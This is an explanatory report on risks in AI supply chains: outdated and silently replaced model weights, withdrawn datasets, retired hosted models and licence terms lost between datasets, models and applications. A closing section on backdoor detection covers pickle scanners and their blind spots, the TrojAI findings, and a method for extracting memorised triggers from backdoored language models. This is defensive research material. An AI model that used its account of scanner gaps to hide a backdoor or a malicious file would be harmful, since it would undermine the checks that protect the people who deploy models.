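A product can depend on an outdated model even if the model its engineers chose is current. Suppose the laboratory that made the document-search assistant's base model released a corrected version in March 2026. The research group had already started fine-tuning the old version, and published the fine-tuned model in June.

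| Model | Release in use | Newest suitable release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised file | 10 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | 0 days |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 0 days |
| Base model | 1 September 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 181 days |

An engineer who looked for a newer version of the quantised file would find none. To discover that the file was out of date, the engineer would have to trace it back to the base model and find out which version the research group used. The `base_model` field on Hugging Face normally gives only the parent model's name, so it might not identify the version.

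The company can't fix this by downloading the new base model. The research group would have to repeat the fine-tuning, the volunteer quantise the result, and the contractor then retrain the adapter. If any of them has lost interest in the project, the correction never reaches the company.

### Projects add models more often than they replace them

*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often developers change the models in their products. The researchers collected 4,988 releases of 323 open-source Python projects, identified the models in each release from its code, and compared each release with the next. They excluded the period before each project adopted its first model, which left 2,814 transitions between consecutive releases from 310 projects.

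Models changed in 406 of the transitions (14.4 per cent), and software libraries in 38.1 per cent. The kinds of change also differed.

| Kind of change | Share of model changes | Share of library changes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removal | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacement by a different model or library | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Update to a new version | Not counted | 38.9% |

Some of the additions are new uses of a model the project already had, but the number of models still tended to grow. In development lines where it rose, it typically doubled, and in 41.2 per cent of those lines the developers never removed or replaced a model. Developers also added more models as projects matured, with 8.0 per cent of additions in the first sixth of a project's history and 22.5 per cent in the last sixth.

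Developers often add a model for a new task and keep the old one for its original job. They also add models to test the ones they have. Of the 328 changes with a stated reason, about a third were for such testing, and only 11 were made in response to an update to an upstream model or library.

These figures don't measure how many of the models were out of date. A project may keep a model because it still works well, and Banyongrakkul and colleagues did not check whether a better version was available. Their method compares model names, so it also can't detect when a publisher replaces the weights behind a name, which changes the product's model without any action by its developers.

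### New weights without new version numbers

Publishers replace weights far more often than they announce new versions. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* examined 52,227 language models and found version numbers in the names of only 3,471 (6.64 per cent), although the models' repositories recorded 524,419 changes to weight files.

The study counts each of those changes as a potential version, which must overstate the total, because a publisher may upload a file in several parts, convert it to another format or save unfinished stages of training. But even if only one change in 20 produced a meaningfully different model, there would be over 26,000 versions, more than seven times the number of models with a version in their names.

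Model names therefore don't identify the intermediate versions. A publisher might replace the weights of "v1" three times before releasing "v2", and only the revision hashes would distinguish the versions. Two companies could both record that they use v1 while running different weights.

Version numbers are also a poor guide to what has changed. In ordinary software, going from 1.1 to 1.2 usually means a smaller change than going from 1 to 2. On Hugging Face, the study found that whole-number versions involved more changes on average (31, compared with 10 for versions such as v1.1). But it found no significant difference in the categories of change, so an engineer can't assume that moving from v1.1 to v1.2 is safe.

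Many publishers also put each new version in a separate repository. A program that loads the old name never receives the new version, and no automatic tool can reliably link the two repositories. Of the 539 models that Banyongrakkul and colleagues found in use, only 15.9 per cent had any sign of a version in their names.

### Corrections that never reach the hub

Many teams develop a model's code on GitHub and publish its weights on Hugging Face, and they usually have to keep the two consistent by hand. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues compared the timing of activity on the two sites for 904 widely downloaded models in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025). They grouped the models into 325 families, each developed in one GitHub repository, and found eight patterns. The table gives the shares of the three most common patterns and the two rarest.

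| Overlap between the two sites | Rare activity | Irregular activity | Frequent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Rare (14.2%) | Intermittent | Frequent (2.5%) |
| Partial | Sparse (15.4%) | Disperse (39.4%) | Dense partial (1.5%) |
| None | Rare disjoint | Sporadic disjoint | Not found |

In the disperse pattern, developers sometimes work on both sites at once but often continue on one after activity on the other has stopped. This pattern applied to 15.5 per cent of recent families and 60 per cent of mature ones. The average delay between activity on the two sites ranged from 0.87 days in the frequent pattern to 127 days in the sporadic disjoint pattern.

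The researchers compared the dates of changes and not their content, so these delays don't measure how long a particular correction took to arrive. They also read 80 GitHub changes made while the matching Hugging Face repository had been inactive for at least three months. Most, such as reorganised code, did not need a counterpart on the hub. Others appeared to need one, including corrections to tokenisers (which split text into the pieces a model reads) and changes that required new weights. Some of these may not have needed one either. For example, one correction in the FastChat project was to the tokeniser of ChatGLM2, a model from a different developer, so it may not have affected FastChat's own models.

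AraBERT, a language model for Arabic, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model's copy on Hugging Face is out of date. On 12 March 2020, its developers corrected a training script on GitHub that had used a fixed number of training steps instead of an adjustable one. They did not upload new weights to Hugging Face until 7 July, 117 days later, and did not say whether those weights included the correction. The public record does not show whether the developers had originally trained the model with the intended number of steps. If they had not, people who downloaded it that spring got a model trained for too long or not long enough.

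### The pinning dilemma

Pinning a model to one revision prevents unnoticed changes, but it also blocks corrections. Without a pin, a program accepts whatever anyone uploads through the publisher's account, including attacks such as the malicious chat templates of November 2026.

| | Correction in the same repository | Correction in a new repository | Tampering in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
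| Pinned | Missed | Missed | Blocked |
| Not pinned | Received at the next download | Missed | Received at the next download |

Many publishers release new model versions in new repositories, which neither pinned nor unpinned programs receive. This weakens the case for leaving a model unpinned. An unpinned product can also run different weights on different servers if one downloaded the model before a change and another after it. Engineers may then be unable to reproduce faults that users report.

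It is safer to pin the model and have someone regularly check for new revisions and repositories. Engineers can then test any new version before moving the pin. This takes continuing work, and if nobody reviews the pin, the model gradually goes out of date. However, Yasmin and colleagues found that few projects pin their models in the first place.

### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

When the makers of a dataset withdraw it, downloaded copies and models trained on it remain. In December 2023, LAION took down LAION-5B, a huge collection of links to captioned images, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen had all disclosed training them on subsets of the collection, and that these models have millions of users. The disclosures do not establish that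 any of these models learned from the illegal images, because each used only part of the collection.

Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of face photographs, from its website in June 2019, telling the *Financial Times* that the research challenge was over. According to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), a group at Imperial College London still offered a cleaned version, along with face-recognition models trained on it. The group had supplied that version as training data for a competition at a 2019 conference.

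Research summarised in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) found that the withdrawn datasets MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were still widely available through file-sharing sites and as derived datasets. Published papers used them hundreds of times in the months after they were withdrawn.

Software projects also kept using MS-Celeb-1M. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 GitHub projects that used it after the withdrawal, and its own search in December 2022 found four. Use may have fallen, or the two searches may have used different methods. Either search could have missed projects that used a derived version under another name. A company that checks its components against a list of withdrawn datasets could miss renamed versions too, and it can check only the datasets that publishers have declared.

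### Hosted models that disappear

A company can keep using a downloaded model indefinitely, but a hosted model stops working on a date its provider chooses. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes in which developers moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and services. The timing analysis covered 3,933 changes. Two people checked a sample of 300 from the wider collection by hand and judged only 62 per cent to be genuine migrations, so Kim adjusted the results to allow for false matches.

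After this adjustment, an estimated 82 per cent of migrations took place after the shutdown date. In the unadjusted data, the median migration took place 39 days after that date.

Far fewer than 82 per cent of the applications are known to have broken. Among the genuine late migrations, the checkers classified 40 per cent as repairs to a working product, 45 per cent as planned changes with no failure mentioned, and the rest as tidying up. Some of the applications may not have been in use. One of the search terms was also an error code that programs receive when a model no longer exists, which could have made failures look more common. But the search could not find abandoned applications that nobody repaired.

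In about 8 per cent of the genuine migrations, error-handling code had hidden the failure, for instance by returning an empty result or an apology. One application for identifying animal breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Kim argues that longer notice would prevent many late migrations. The figures for individual retirements, before adjustment, give mixed support.

| Retired model or service | Notice | Migrations after shutdown |
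|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 days | 97% |
| o1-mini | 182 days | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

Six months' notice did not reliably produce better results than two months'. The Assistants API had much better results, but it is an interface rather than a model, and developers may have planned ahead because leaving it required rewriting code. Across 13 retirements, longer notice was associated with fewer late migrations, but the correlation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). An analysis of individual code changes found a stronger association.

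Experience did little to make migrations more punctual. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73 per cent of migrations were late both the first time and later on. Projects with software that made it easier to switch models were about as late as the others. Since 94 per cent of migrations required changes to source code, Kim suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in the code with providers' retirement dates. Such a check could flag code that uses GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026 along with several other models.

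A provider can also change the model behind a name without causing any errors. Some providers offer dated names, such as "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022", that refer to one fixed version until it is retired. An undated name may refer to different weights from one month to the next, and customers often can't verify which model they are using. They may notice only that answers to familiar questions have changed.

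### When age is a flaw

Replacing the assistant's old model could do more harm than good if it still passes its tests and nobody has reported a relevant error in it. Kim cites research in which instructions written for one model worked much less well with another, and other research in which better average scores hid new errors on particular questions. For example, if the old model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 920, the new model might have gained 60 correct answers and lost 40, and all 40 could be about parental leave. Developers often don't look for such losses. Only 4.5 per cent of the code-change descriptions in Kim's data mentioned a set of tests.

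Replacing a model can also mean replacing the parts built around it, such as the index or the adapter. In Kim's data, applications that only sent instructions to a hosted model typically needed six new lines of code to migrate, while those with a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700.

Passing the tests is a good reason to keep a model if its publisher has only released a newer version, but a poor one if the publisher has withdrawn or corrected the model, because the tests may not cover the fault. For example, a model trained on illegal images can pass every accuracy test. The tests can also go out of date. If a company changes its parental-leave policy and nobody updates the expected answers, an assistant that still gives the old answer will pass.

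## How do licence obligations disappear along the way?

Copyright normally gives the creator of a work the sole right to copy, adapt and distribute it. A licence lets other people do some of these things, usually on conditions that should stay with the work when it is passed on. But people who reuse datasets and models often put a looser licence on the result, or none at all. Researchers have measured how often this happens, but how often it breaks the law is much less certain.

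### What licences allow and require

| Type | Examples | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0, BSD-3-Clause | Use, changes and distribution, including commercially | Include the licence text and keep the copyright notices |
| Copyleft | GPL, AGPL | The same | Release derived works under the same or compatible terms, with source code |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA, LGPL, MPL | The same | Release changed versions under the same or compatible terms, with more freedom to combine them with other work |
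| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | Use and often changes, but not for commercial purposes | Credit the creator |
| Model licence with use restrictions | OpenRAIL, Llama and Gemma licences | Most uses, changes and distribution | Avoid the listed uses and pass the terms on |

According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), anyone who distributes Google's Gemma models, or models derived from them, must include a copy of the Gemma agreement. Prohibited uses vary between model licences. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) reports that almost all of these licences have clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most also cover privacy.

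The creator of a work without a licence keeps all the rights, so others are not free to use it. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, based on an industry analyst firm's scan of about 2.9 million models in May 2026, found no licence on almost 70 per cent of them. Among the rest, Apache-2.0 was the most common licence, about 2.5 times as common as MIT, which came second. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that RAIL licences, the main family with use restrictions, covered 12.1 per cent of licensed models.

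### One embedding model and its 21 datasets

Suppose the document-search assistant uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular text-embedding model. Its label on Hugging Face is Apache-2.0, so the company's engineers would reasonably conclude that they can use it in a commercial product. But the model's publisher declares 21 training datasets, and *Don't Trust the Label* reports that nine have no declared licence. Another three have share-alike terms, which require anyone who adapts the data to release the result on the same terms.

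The model's label reflects none of these facts. An engineer would have to look up each dataset to discover them, and few are likely to do that for a model that already seems free to use. The audit found 1,656 applications on GitHub that use the model. An earlier audit by the same research group counted 907, perhaps because it focused on chains where every part had a permissive label.

*Don't Trust the Label* calls this "license laundering". The term covers both putting a definite licence on something made from unlicensed material and replacing one type of licence with another. The term suggests intent, but the audit measured only labels. A publisher might have believed, perhaps correctly, that a dataset's licence doesn't extend to a model trained on it.

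### Does the label have a licence behind it?

A label such as "apache-2.0" only names a licence. The permission and its conditions are in the licence text, which anyone passing on the work must include. In February 2026 Jewitt and colleagues checked for that text in chains where a dataset, a model trained on it and an application using the model all had permissive labels. They searched the files of each with a licence-detection tool and counted a licence text as present if at least 90 per cent of it matched the standard wording.

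| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The licence text was missing from 96.5 per cent of the datasets and 95.8 per cent of the models. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both the text and a notice.

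The contrast with applications probably comes from the design of the two sites. GitHub projects conventionally have a separate licence file, whereas Hugging Face publishers normally record the licence in the model card's metadata. The card then displays the licence's name, so publishers may see no reason to add a file.

The missing files cause problems for people who want to comply. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, has no licence text, so its users have none to copy. But even when a dataset or model included everything required, people downstream seldom kept the copyright notice. The notice remained in 16 of 58 models trained on such datasets (27.59 per cent) and in 121 of 2,104 applications using such models (5.75 per cent).

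These last two figures probably overstate the number of broken conditions. Jewitt and colleagues searched for the exact wording of the original notice, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, so they did not count a credit in different words. They also identified applications by the code that loads a model, and many of these applications download the weights only when they run. Permissive licences mainly impose their conditions on people who distribute copies, so a developer who distributes no weights may not have to include the notice.

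### Do the terms survive the chain?

*Don't Trust the Label*, published in July 2026, compared the licences along 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model and an application. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. The audit also counted vague labels such as "other" as undeclared, so some of these works may have custom licences that their creators chose.

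The top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset led to a licensed model. One popular example is ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled images, which has no licence that the audit could classify. Publishers used it to train 243 of the models and gave 208 of those a definite licence. Through these models, the dataset reached 1,709 applications.

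The 62.3 per cent is a share of chains rather than products. Each combination of dataset and user counts separately, so a model with many of both appears in a huge number of chains. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone could produce 21 × 1,656 = 34,776 chains, or 15 per cent of the total. An audit that counted each application once might give a quite different figure.

Where all three parts had a declared licence, the audit checked whether the application had the same type of licence as the dataset. It did in 95.1 per cent of cases where the dataset's licence was permissive, but in less than 7 per cent for every type with stronger obligations. For share-alike licences, the rate was 4.7 per cent (739 of 15,678 chains). When a stricter licence did not carry over, the application nearly always had a permissive one instead.

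The 95.1 per cent doesn't show that developers took care to preserve permissive terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found permissive terms in 91.1 per cent of application licences in a similar set of chains. If developers choose licences at that rate without looking at what they have built on, a permissive dataset will match the application about nine times in ten by chance. Matching labels also don't show that anyone kept the conditions, since copyright notices rarely reached the applications.

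The stage at which terms disappear depends on the licence. *Don't Trust the Label* found that 55.8 per cent of use-restricted model licences on datasets carried over to the models, but only 4.2 per cent carried over from models to applications. Copyleft terms showed the opposite pattern, with 0.9 per cent surviving the first step and 39.0 per cent the second. This may be because application developers have worked with copyleft for decades and have tools that detect it, while lists of prohibited uses are new to them. For example, the code-writing model StarCoder has a licence with use restrictions, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications that use it carry no such licence.

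Terms also change when one model is made from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared models with their declared base models and found that most licence changes were from restrictive and commercial licences to permissive and copyleft ones. RedMonk gives the example of publishers who put an Apache licence on models trained using Llama, which they can't validly do because nobody can grant rights they don't have.

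The chains that start from datasets can cover only the 7.1 per cent of models that declare their training data, and the researchers selected popular models from within that group. The direction of the resulting bias is unknown. Publishers who declare their data may be more careful about licences than others, which would mean the true situation is worse, or they may just be more open about using datasets with awkward terms.

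### How often do applications drop restrictions?

The step from model to application is easier to study because it doesn't depend on declared training data. In a 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues started with 9,112 well-liked models and found 136,375 code repositories that used them. They then applied compatibility rules to 362,424 pairs of model and application licences. Under those rules, 128,568 pairs, or 35.5 per cent, had a conflict.

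The result depends heavily on which rules are used. The researchers also applied two existing rule sets to their data, one from an earlier study of model reuse and one from the European Commission.

| Step | The study's own rules | Earlier study's rules | European Commission's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

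Nearly all the disagreement about applications concerns use-restricted model licences, which conventional rules don't handle. Using a model with such a licence in a permissively licensed application accounts for 84.9 per cent of the reported conflicts. Without these conflicts, the conflict rate would fall from 35.5 to 5.3 per cent.

The study is right that a checker should not ignore use restrictions, but a permissive label on the application is weak evidence that its developer has broken them. The label normally covers the developer's own code, and according to the study, model licences generally let developers license that code differently as long as they include the model's terms. MIT doesn't prevent a developer from including those terms. The 35.5 per cent is therefore better treated as the share of cases that need a closer look than as the share of developers who have broken a licence.

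### From a lost label to a legal breach

Researchers disagree about which lost licence labels are violations. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats a change from copyleft to permissive terms as a violation, but it treats some other mismatches only as signs of risk because nobody has settled how software licences apply to models. Even the copyleft case is uncertain if the change happens at a training step.

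In the United States, training may be fair use, which is copying that the law allows without the owner's permission. If it is, a developer doesn't need a dataset's licence to train on it, and copyright law would not bind the developer to the licence's conditions. Two federal rulings in 2025, one for Anthropic and one for Meta, largely favoured the developers on training.

Fair use is a defence that the developer has to prove, and it depends on the facts of each case. A court rejected it in a case that Thomson Reuters brought against Ross Intelligence, whose legal research product arguably competed with the material it had learned from. Ross had closed years before the ruling because of the cost of the case. Courts in other countries apply different law, so a company that sells a product in several countries can't rely on an American defence alone. Jewitt and colleagues conclude that a documented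 licence is valuable mainly because it saves a company from making this argument.

Share-alike and copyleft conditions generally apply only to works based on the original, so whether a dataset's terms extend to a model also depends on whether the weights are a copy or adaptation of the training data. If the weights contain only statistical relationships, a publisher could argue that they are a new work that the dataset's terms don't cover. However, models can memorise passages almost word for word, and some scholars compare training to compressing the data. If courts accept that comparison, publishers will have a much stronger reason to apply the dataset's terms to their models.

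The ruling on Anthropic suggests that even this might not decide a case. The judge assumed, as the suing authors contended, that the trained models contained compressed copies of their books, and still found the training to be fair use. But the judge also relied on the fact that filters between the model and its users kept infringing copies from reaching the public. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, whereas someone who uploads weights to a hub distributes whatever those weights contain. The ruling does not settle that situation.

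Copyright may not protect a model's weights, because it generally requires human authorship and a computer calculates the weights automatically. This would weaken the licences on models rather than those on datasets. Without copyright, a model's publisher could enforce its restrictions only as a contract, and contracts normally bind only the people who agreed to them. A user who downloaded the weights from a stranger's copy might never have agreed to anything. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) describes use-restricted licences more as tools for setting norms than as binding contracts.

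Publishers can also enforce their terms by requiring users to accept an agreement before downloading, or by complaining to the hub. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a singing model based on the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Its staff reasoned that people were using the model for political purposes, which broke a custom licence on one of its components. The removal did not require a court to decide whether that licence was enforceable.

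Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse may fall outside a licence if the licence text is missing, leaving the user with no permission. They cite courts that have enforced open-source conditions, including a US appeals court in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* and a French appeals court that awarded substantial damages in 2024 for breaches of the GPL. *Don't Trust the Label* cites a 2023 Milan decision that a company retroactively lost its licence by failing to comply with it.

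In those cases, however, the defendants had ignored conditions that the owners had set, whereas here the owners themselves left out the licence text. A publisher who labels a model "apache-2.0" has publicly stated which licence applies, and its text is easy to find. That publisher would find it difficult to sue someone for relying on the label. Users can also add the standard text themselves, although they can't make up a missing copyright notice. A missing file is therefore a weak reason to think that a grant is void, but it makes the grant harder to prove if the publisher later changes the label.

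A licence label gives users no rights if the person who applied it had no right to grant them. There is also a strong case for a breach when someone directly uses a model in a way its licence forbids. *Don't Trust the Label* mentions an application that has no declared licence but uses SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a language model whose licence bans commercial use. A company that built a paid service on the application could unknowingly break the ban, and arguments about training data would be no defence.

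### Books3 and *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, is the best-known example of a false licence label. It circulated under an MIT licence, although its distributors had no rights to the books. Developers used it to train models including Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT, which they released under their own terms. In 2023 a Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal.

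The court record only partly supports the claim in *Don't Trust the Label* that Anthropic's 1.5-billion-dollar settlement with authors was the cost of this kind of laundering, because no misleading label was involved. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3 in early 2021, knowing that it was pirated. The company later downloaded at least five million books from LibGen and at least two million from PiLiMi, both also pirate libraries.

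The court treated the various copies separately.

| Copies | Ruling in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Copies made to train particular models | Fair use |
| Scans of printed books that Anthropic had bought, replacing the paper copies | Fair use |
| Pirated copies kept in a permanent, general-purpose library | Not fair use |

The case was then due to go to trial over the pirated library. In July 2025, the *Order on Class Certification* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone who owned the relevant rights in books from LibGen and PiLiMi, if the books met conditions such as timely registration. It did not allow this for Books3, because the judge decided that identifying its books would be too difficult. LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogues of titles, authors and standard book numbers, while Books3 had less complete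 records and files.

The settlement therefore doesn't cover a book just because it was in Books3. Many authors with books in that collection will still receive money, because popular titles tended to appear in all three libraries. But if a book was only in Books3, poor record-keeping benefited the company that had copied it. The book's owner could still sue individually, at much greater expense.

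The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, lists 482,460 works. The settlement provides about $3,000 for each before costs and fees, and by April owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works. Anthropic did not obtain a licence for future use. The authors gave up their claims over past copying of the listed works, but kept any claims about the models' output or about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026.

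The case shows that obtaining data unlawfully can be extremely expensive even if training on it is lawful. Other developers who downloaded the same libraries could face similar claims, although the settlement doesn't bind other courts and ended the case before any appeals court decided the fair-use questions. The case is much weaker evidence of danger to companies downstream. The authors sued the company that had copied the books, not businesses that used Claude, and nobody's liability depended on a licence that had changed between a dataset and a model. If the document-search assistant contained a model trained on Books3, its makers would have more reason to worry about the model being withdrawn than about having to pay a similar settlement.

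### Automatic checkers and simpler licences

Like other dependency tools, automatic tools for finding licence conflicts in ordinary software miss models and datasets. Researchers have built prototypes for AI components, including ModelGo, which looks for conflicts in the graph of a project's components, and LicenseRec, which Jewitt and colleagues developed for their 2025 study.

LicenseRec represents each licence as a set of permissions, duties and prohibitions. Two licences conflict if, for example, one requires a developer to publish source code and the other forbids it. If the tool finds a conflict, it looks for licences that are compatible with every upstream component and suggests up to five of each type. It found at least one suggestion for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts between models and applications, and for 78.0 per cent of those between datasets and models.

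Those percentages measure how often the tool could propose another licence, not how accurate it is. It can also propose one for a conflict it has reported incorrectly. The researchers compared LicenseRec with other rule sets but not with the judgement of lawyers, and the rule sets disagreed widely about how many conflicts there were. There is no reliable figure for how often any of these tools is right.

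Changing an application's licence also doesn't change the licence terms of the components inside it. If a model's licence forbids commercial use, the company has to replace the model or negotiate with its owner. If a use-restricted licence requires the company to include its terms, someone still has to add them to the product and make sure customers observe them.

Incomplete records limit the checkers further. *Don't Trust the Label* cites a finding that 65.0 per cent of models and 74.7 per cent of datasets on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag, so a checker has nothing to compare. Some Kimi and Mistral models have a "modified MIT" licence, which RedMonk does not consider open source and publishers usually tag as "other". A wrong label is worse, since the checker will accept it. If the assistant's engineers checked only all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and their own code, the Apache-2.0 label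 would trigger no warning, because the doubtful terms are one step upstream. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) finds that analysts still have few interactive tools for connecting legal rules with multi-step chains.

*Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that the licences are part of the problem. Model publishers choose among software licences, licences for creative works and licences that companies wrote for their own models, with no accepted standard for which to use. The paper illustrates the resulting legal risks with real repositories on Hugging Face and proposes the ModelGo Licenses, a new family designed for models.

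Clearer terms would help answer questions that existing licences leave open, such as whether a fine-tuned model counts as a derived work. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted 162 types of licence on the hub, and a new family such as ModelGo adds to that number unless publishers give up older ones. New licences also can't fix the licensing of models already in circulation. A publisher who trained on nine unlicensed datasets would have no more right to grant a ModelGo licence than an Apache one.

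## Can scanning or testing find a backdoor?

Scanners can find many malicious files and some kinds of backdoor, but no current method can show that a model has no backdoor. The methods differ mainly in what they inspect.

| Method | What it inspects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| File scanning | Code and structure in the files | Can't see a backdoor in the weights |
| Trigger search | The model's responses to many inputs | Works best on short, fixed triggers |
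| Weight analysis | The numbers, often beside those of a trusted copy | Flags harmless fine-tuning too |
| Activity monitoring | Internal calculations as the model runs | Often needs the trigger to appear first |

### File scanners

A file scanner reads a model's files before any program loads them. It mainly targets pickle files, which are still common, because they can run code. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 recent Hugging Face repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 929 of them, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

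Most pickle scanners check the names of the functions a file imports against a list. ModelScan has a list of dangerous functions, Fickling has a list of safe ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both. But a function's name doesn't show what a particular file uses it for. Python's `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name, can help an attacker reach a dangerous function, but many harmless image-recognition models need it to load.

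Qin and colleagues tested these scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files each scanner could read, which makes the older scanners look better than they are. ModelScan's 8.4 per cent means that it missed 7 of the 83 malicious files it could read. It could not read another nine, so it caught 76 of the 92. All three older scanners failed to read the same seven malicious files, whose packaging the loading software handles differently from the scanners. Engineers should therefore treat a file as unscanned if its scan ends in an error.

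DITTO uses the loading software to find the pickle instructions, then traces them without running the dangerous ones. It passes the relevant steps to a language model, which checks whether they do anything besides rebuild the saved model. DITTO's accuracy depends on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, it missed 24 malicious files, most of them harmless demonstrations of an attack, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. Qin and colleagues assembled the test files themselves, so an independent test might be less favourable.

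Hugging Face's scan labels are a poor guide to which pickle files are malicious. Of 8,859 files with a valid scan result, 2,998 were labeled "caution" and 21 were labeled "unsafe". Researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Another 685 pickle files had no valid result.

Hugging Face runs several companies' scanners and displays the most severe verdict, so one scanner's false alarm is enough to give a model a bad label. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that this happened to harmless models built with Keras, a library for neural networks, if they contained a small piece of custom code. Hugging Face also labeled two malicious test files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported Skops, the less common format they used.

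### What TrojAI learned about looking inside models

File scanners treat weights as plain data, so finding a trained backdoor requires other methods. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop them. Research teams built detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

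Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had a set of reference models to compare against. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect this way. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It took much more computing power than weight analysis but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the test models grew.

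With either approach, a detector built for image models often failed on language models, and adapting it took considerable work. The teams also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model learns by accident. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Finding an input that reliably causes a wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted the fault, although an attacker could still exploit it.

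The report describes finding backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, mainly because the models accept so many inputs. A vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token sequences, far too many to try.

### Microsoft's search for memorised triggers

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a way to narrow the search in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They had noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well. Their scanner makes a model reproduce some of those examples and looks for the trigger among them.

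1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so the model makes up a message of its own. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing words.
2. It finds strings that recur in the resulting texts.
3. It breaks those strings into short sequences and scores each one as a possible trigger.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

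The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate *x*, it is roughly

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

*A* measures how much attention the model gives the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, *H* measures how unpredictable the model's output is, and *D* measures how probable its normal answer remains. The other three symbols are fixed weights. A real trigger tends to make all three measures low, because the model largely ignores the rest of the prompt and switches to the planted response, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

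The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made themselves.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that repeats a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (87.8%) |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five misses in the first row, the scanner ranked part of the planted sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the recurring strings it had selected did not include the trigger. The scanner did better than two earlier methods on the same kinds of model. For example, it found 83.3 per cent of the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 76.9 per cent for BAIT, which searches for the planted output, and 41.6 per cent for ICLScan, which works only if the user already knows the planted behaviour.

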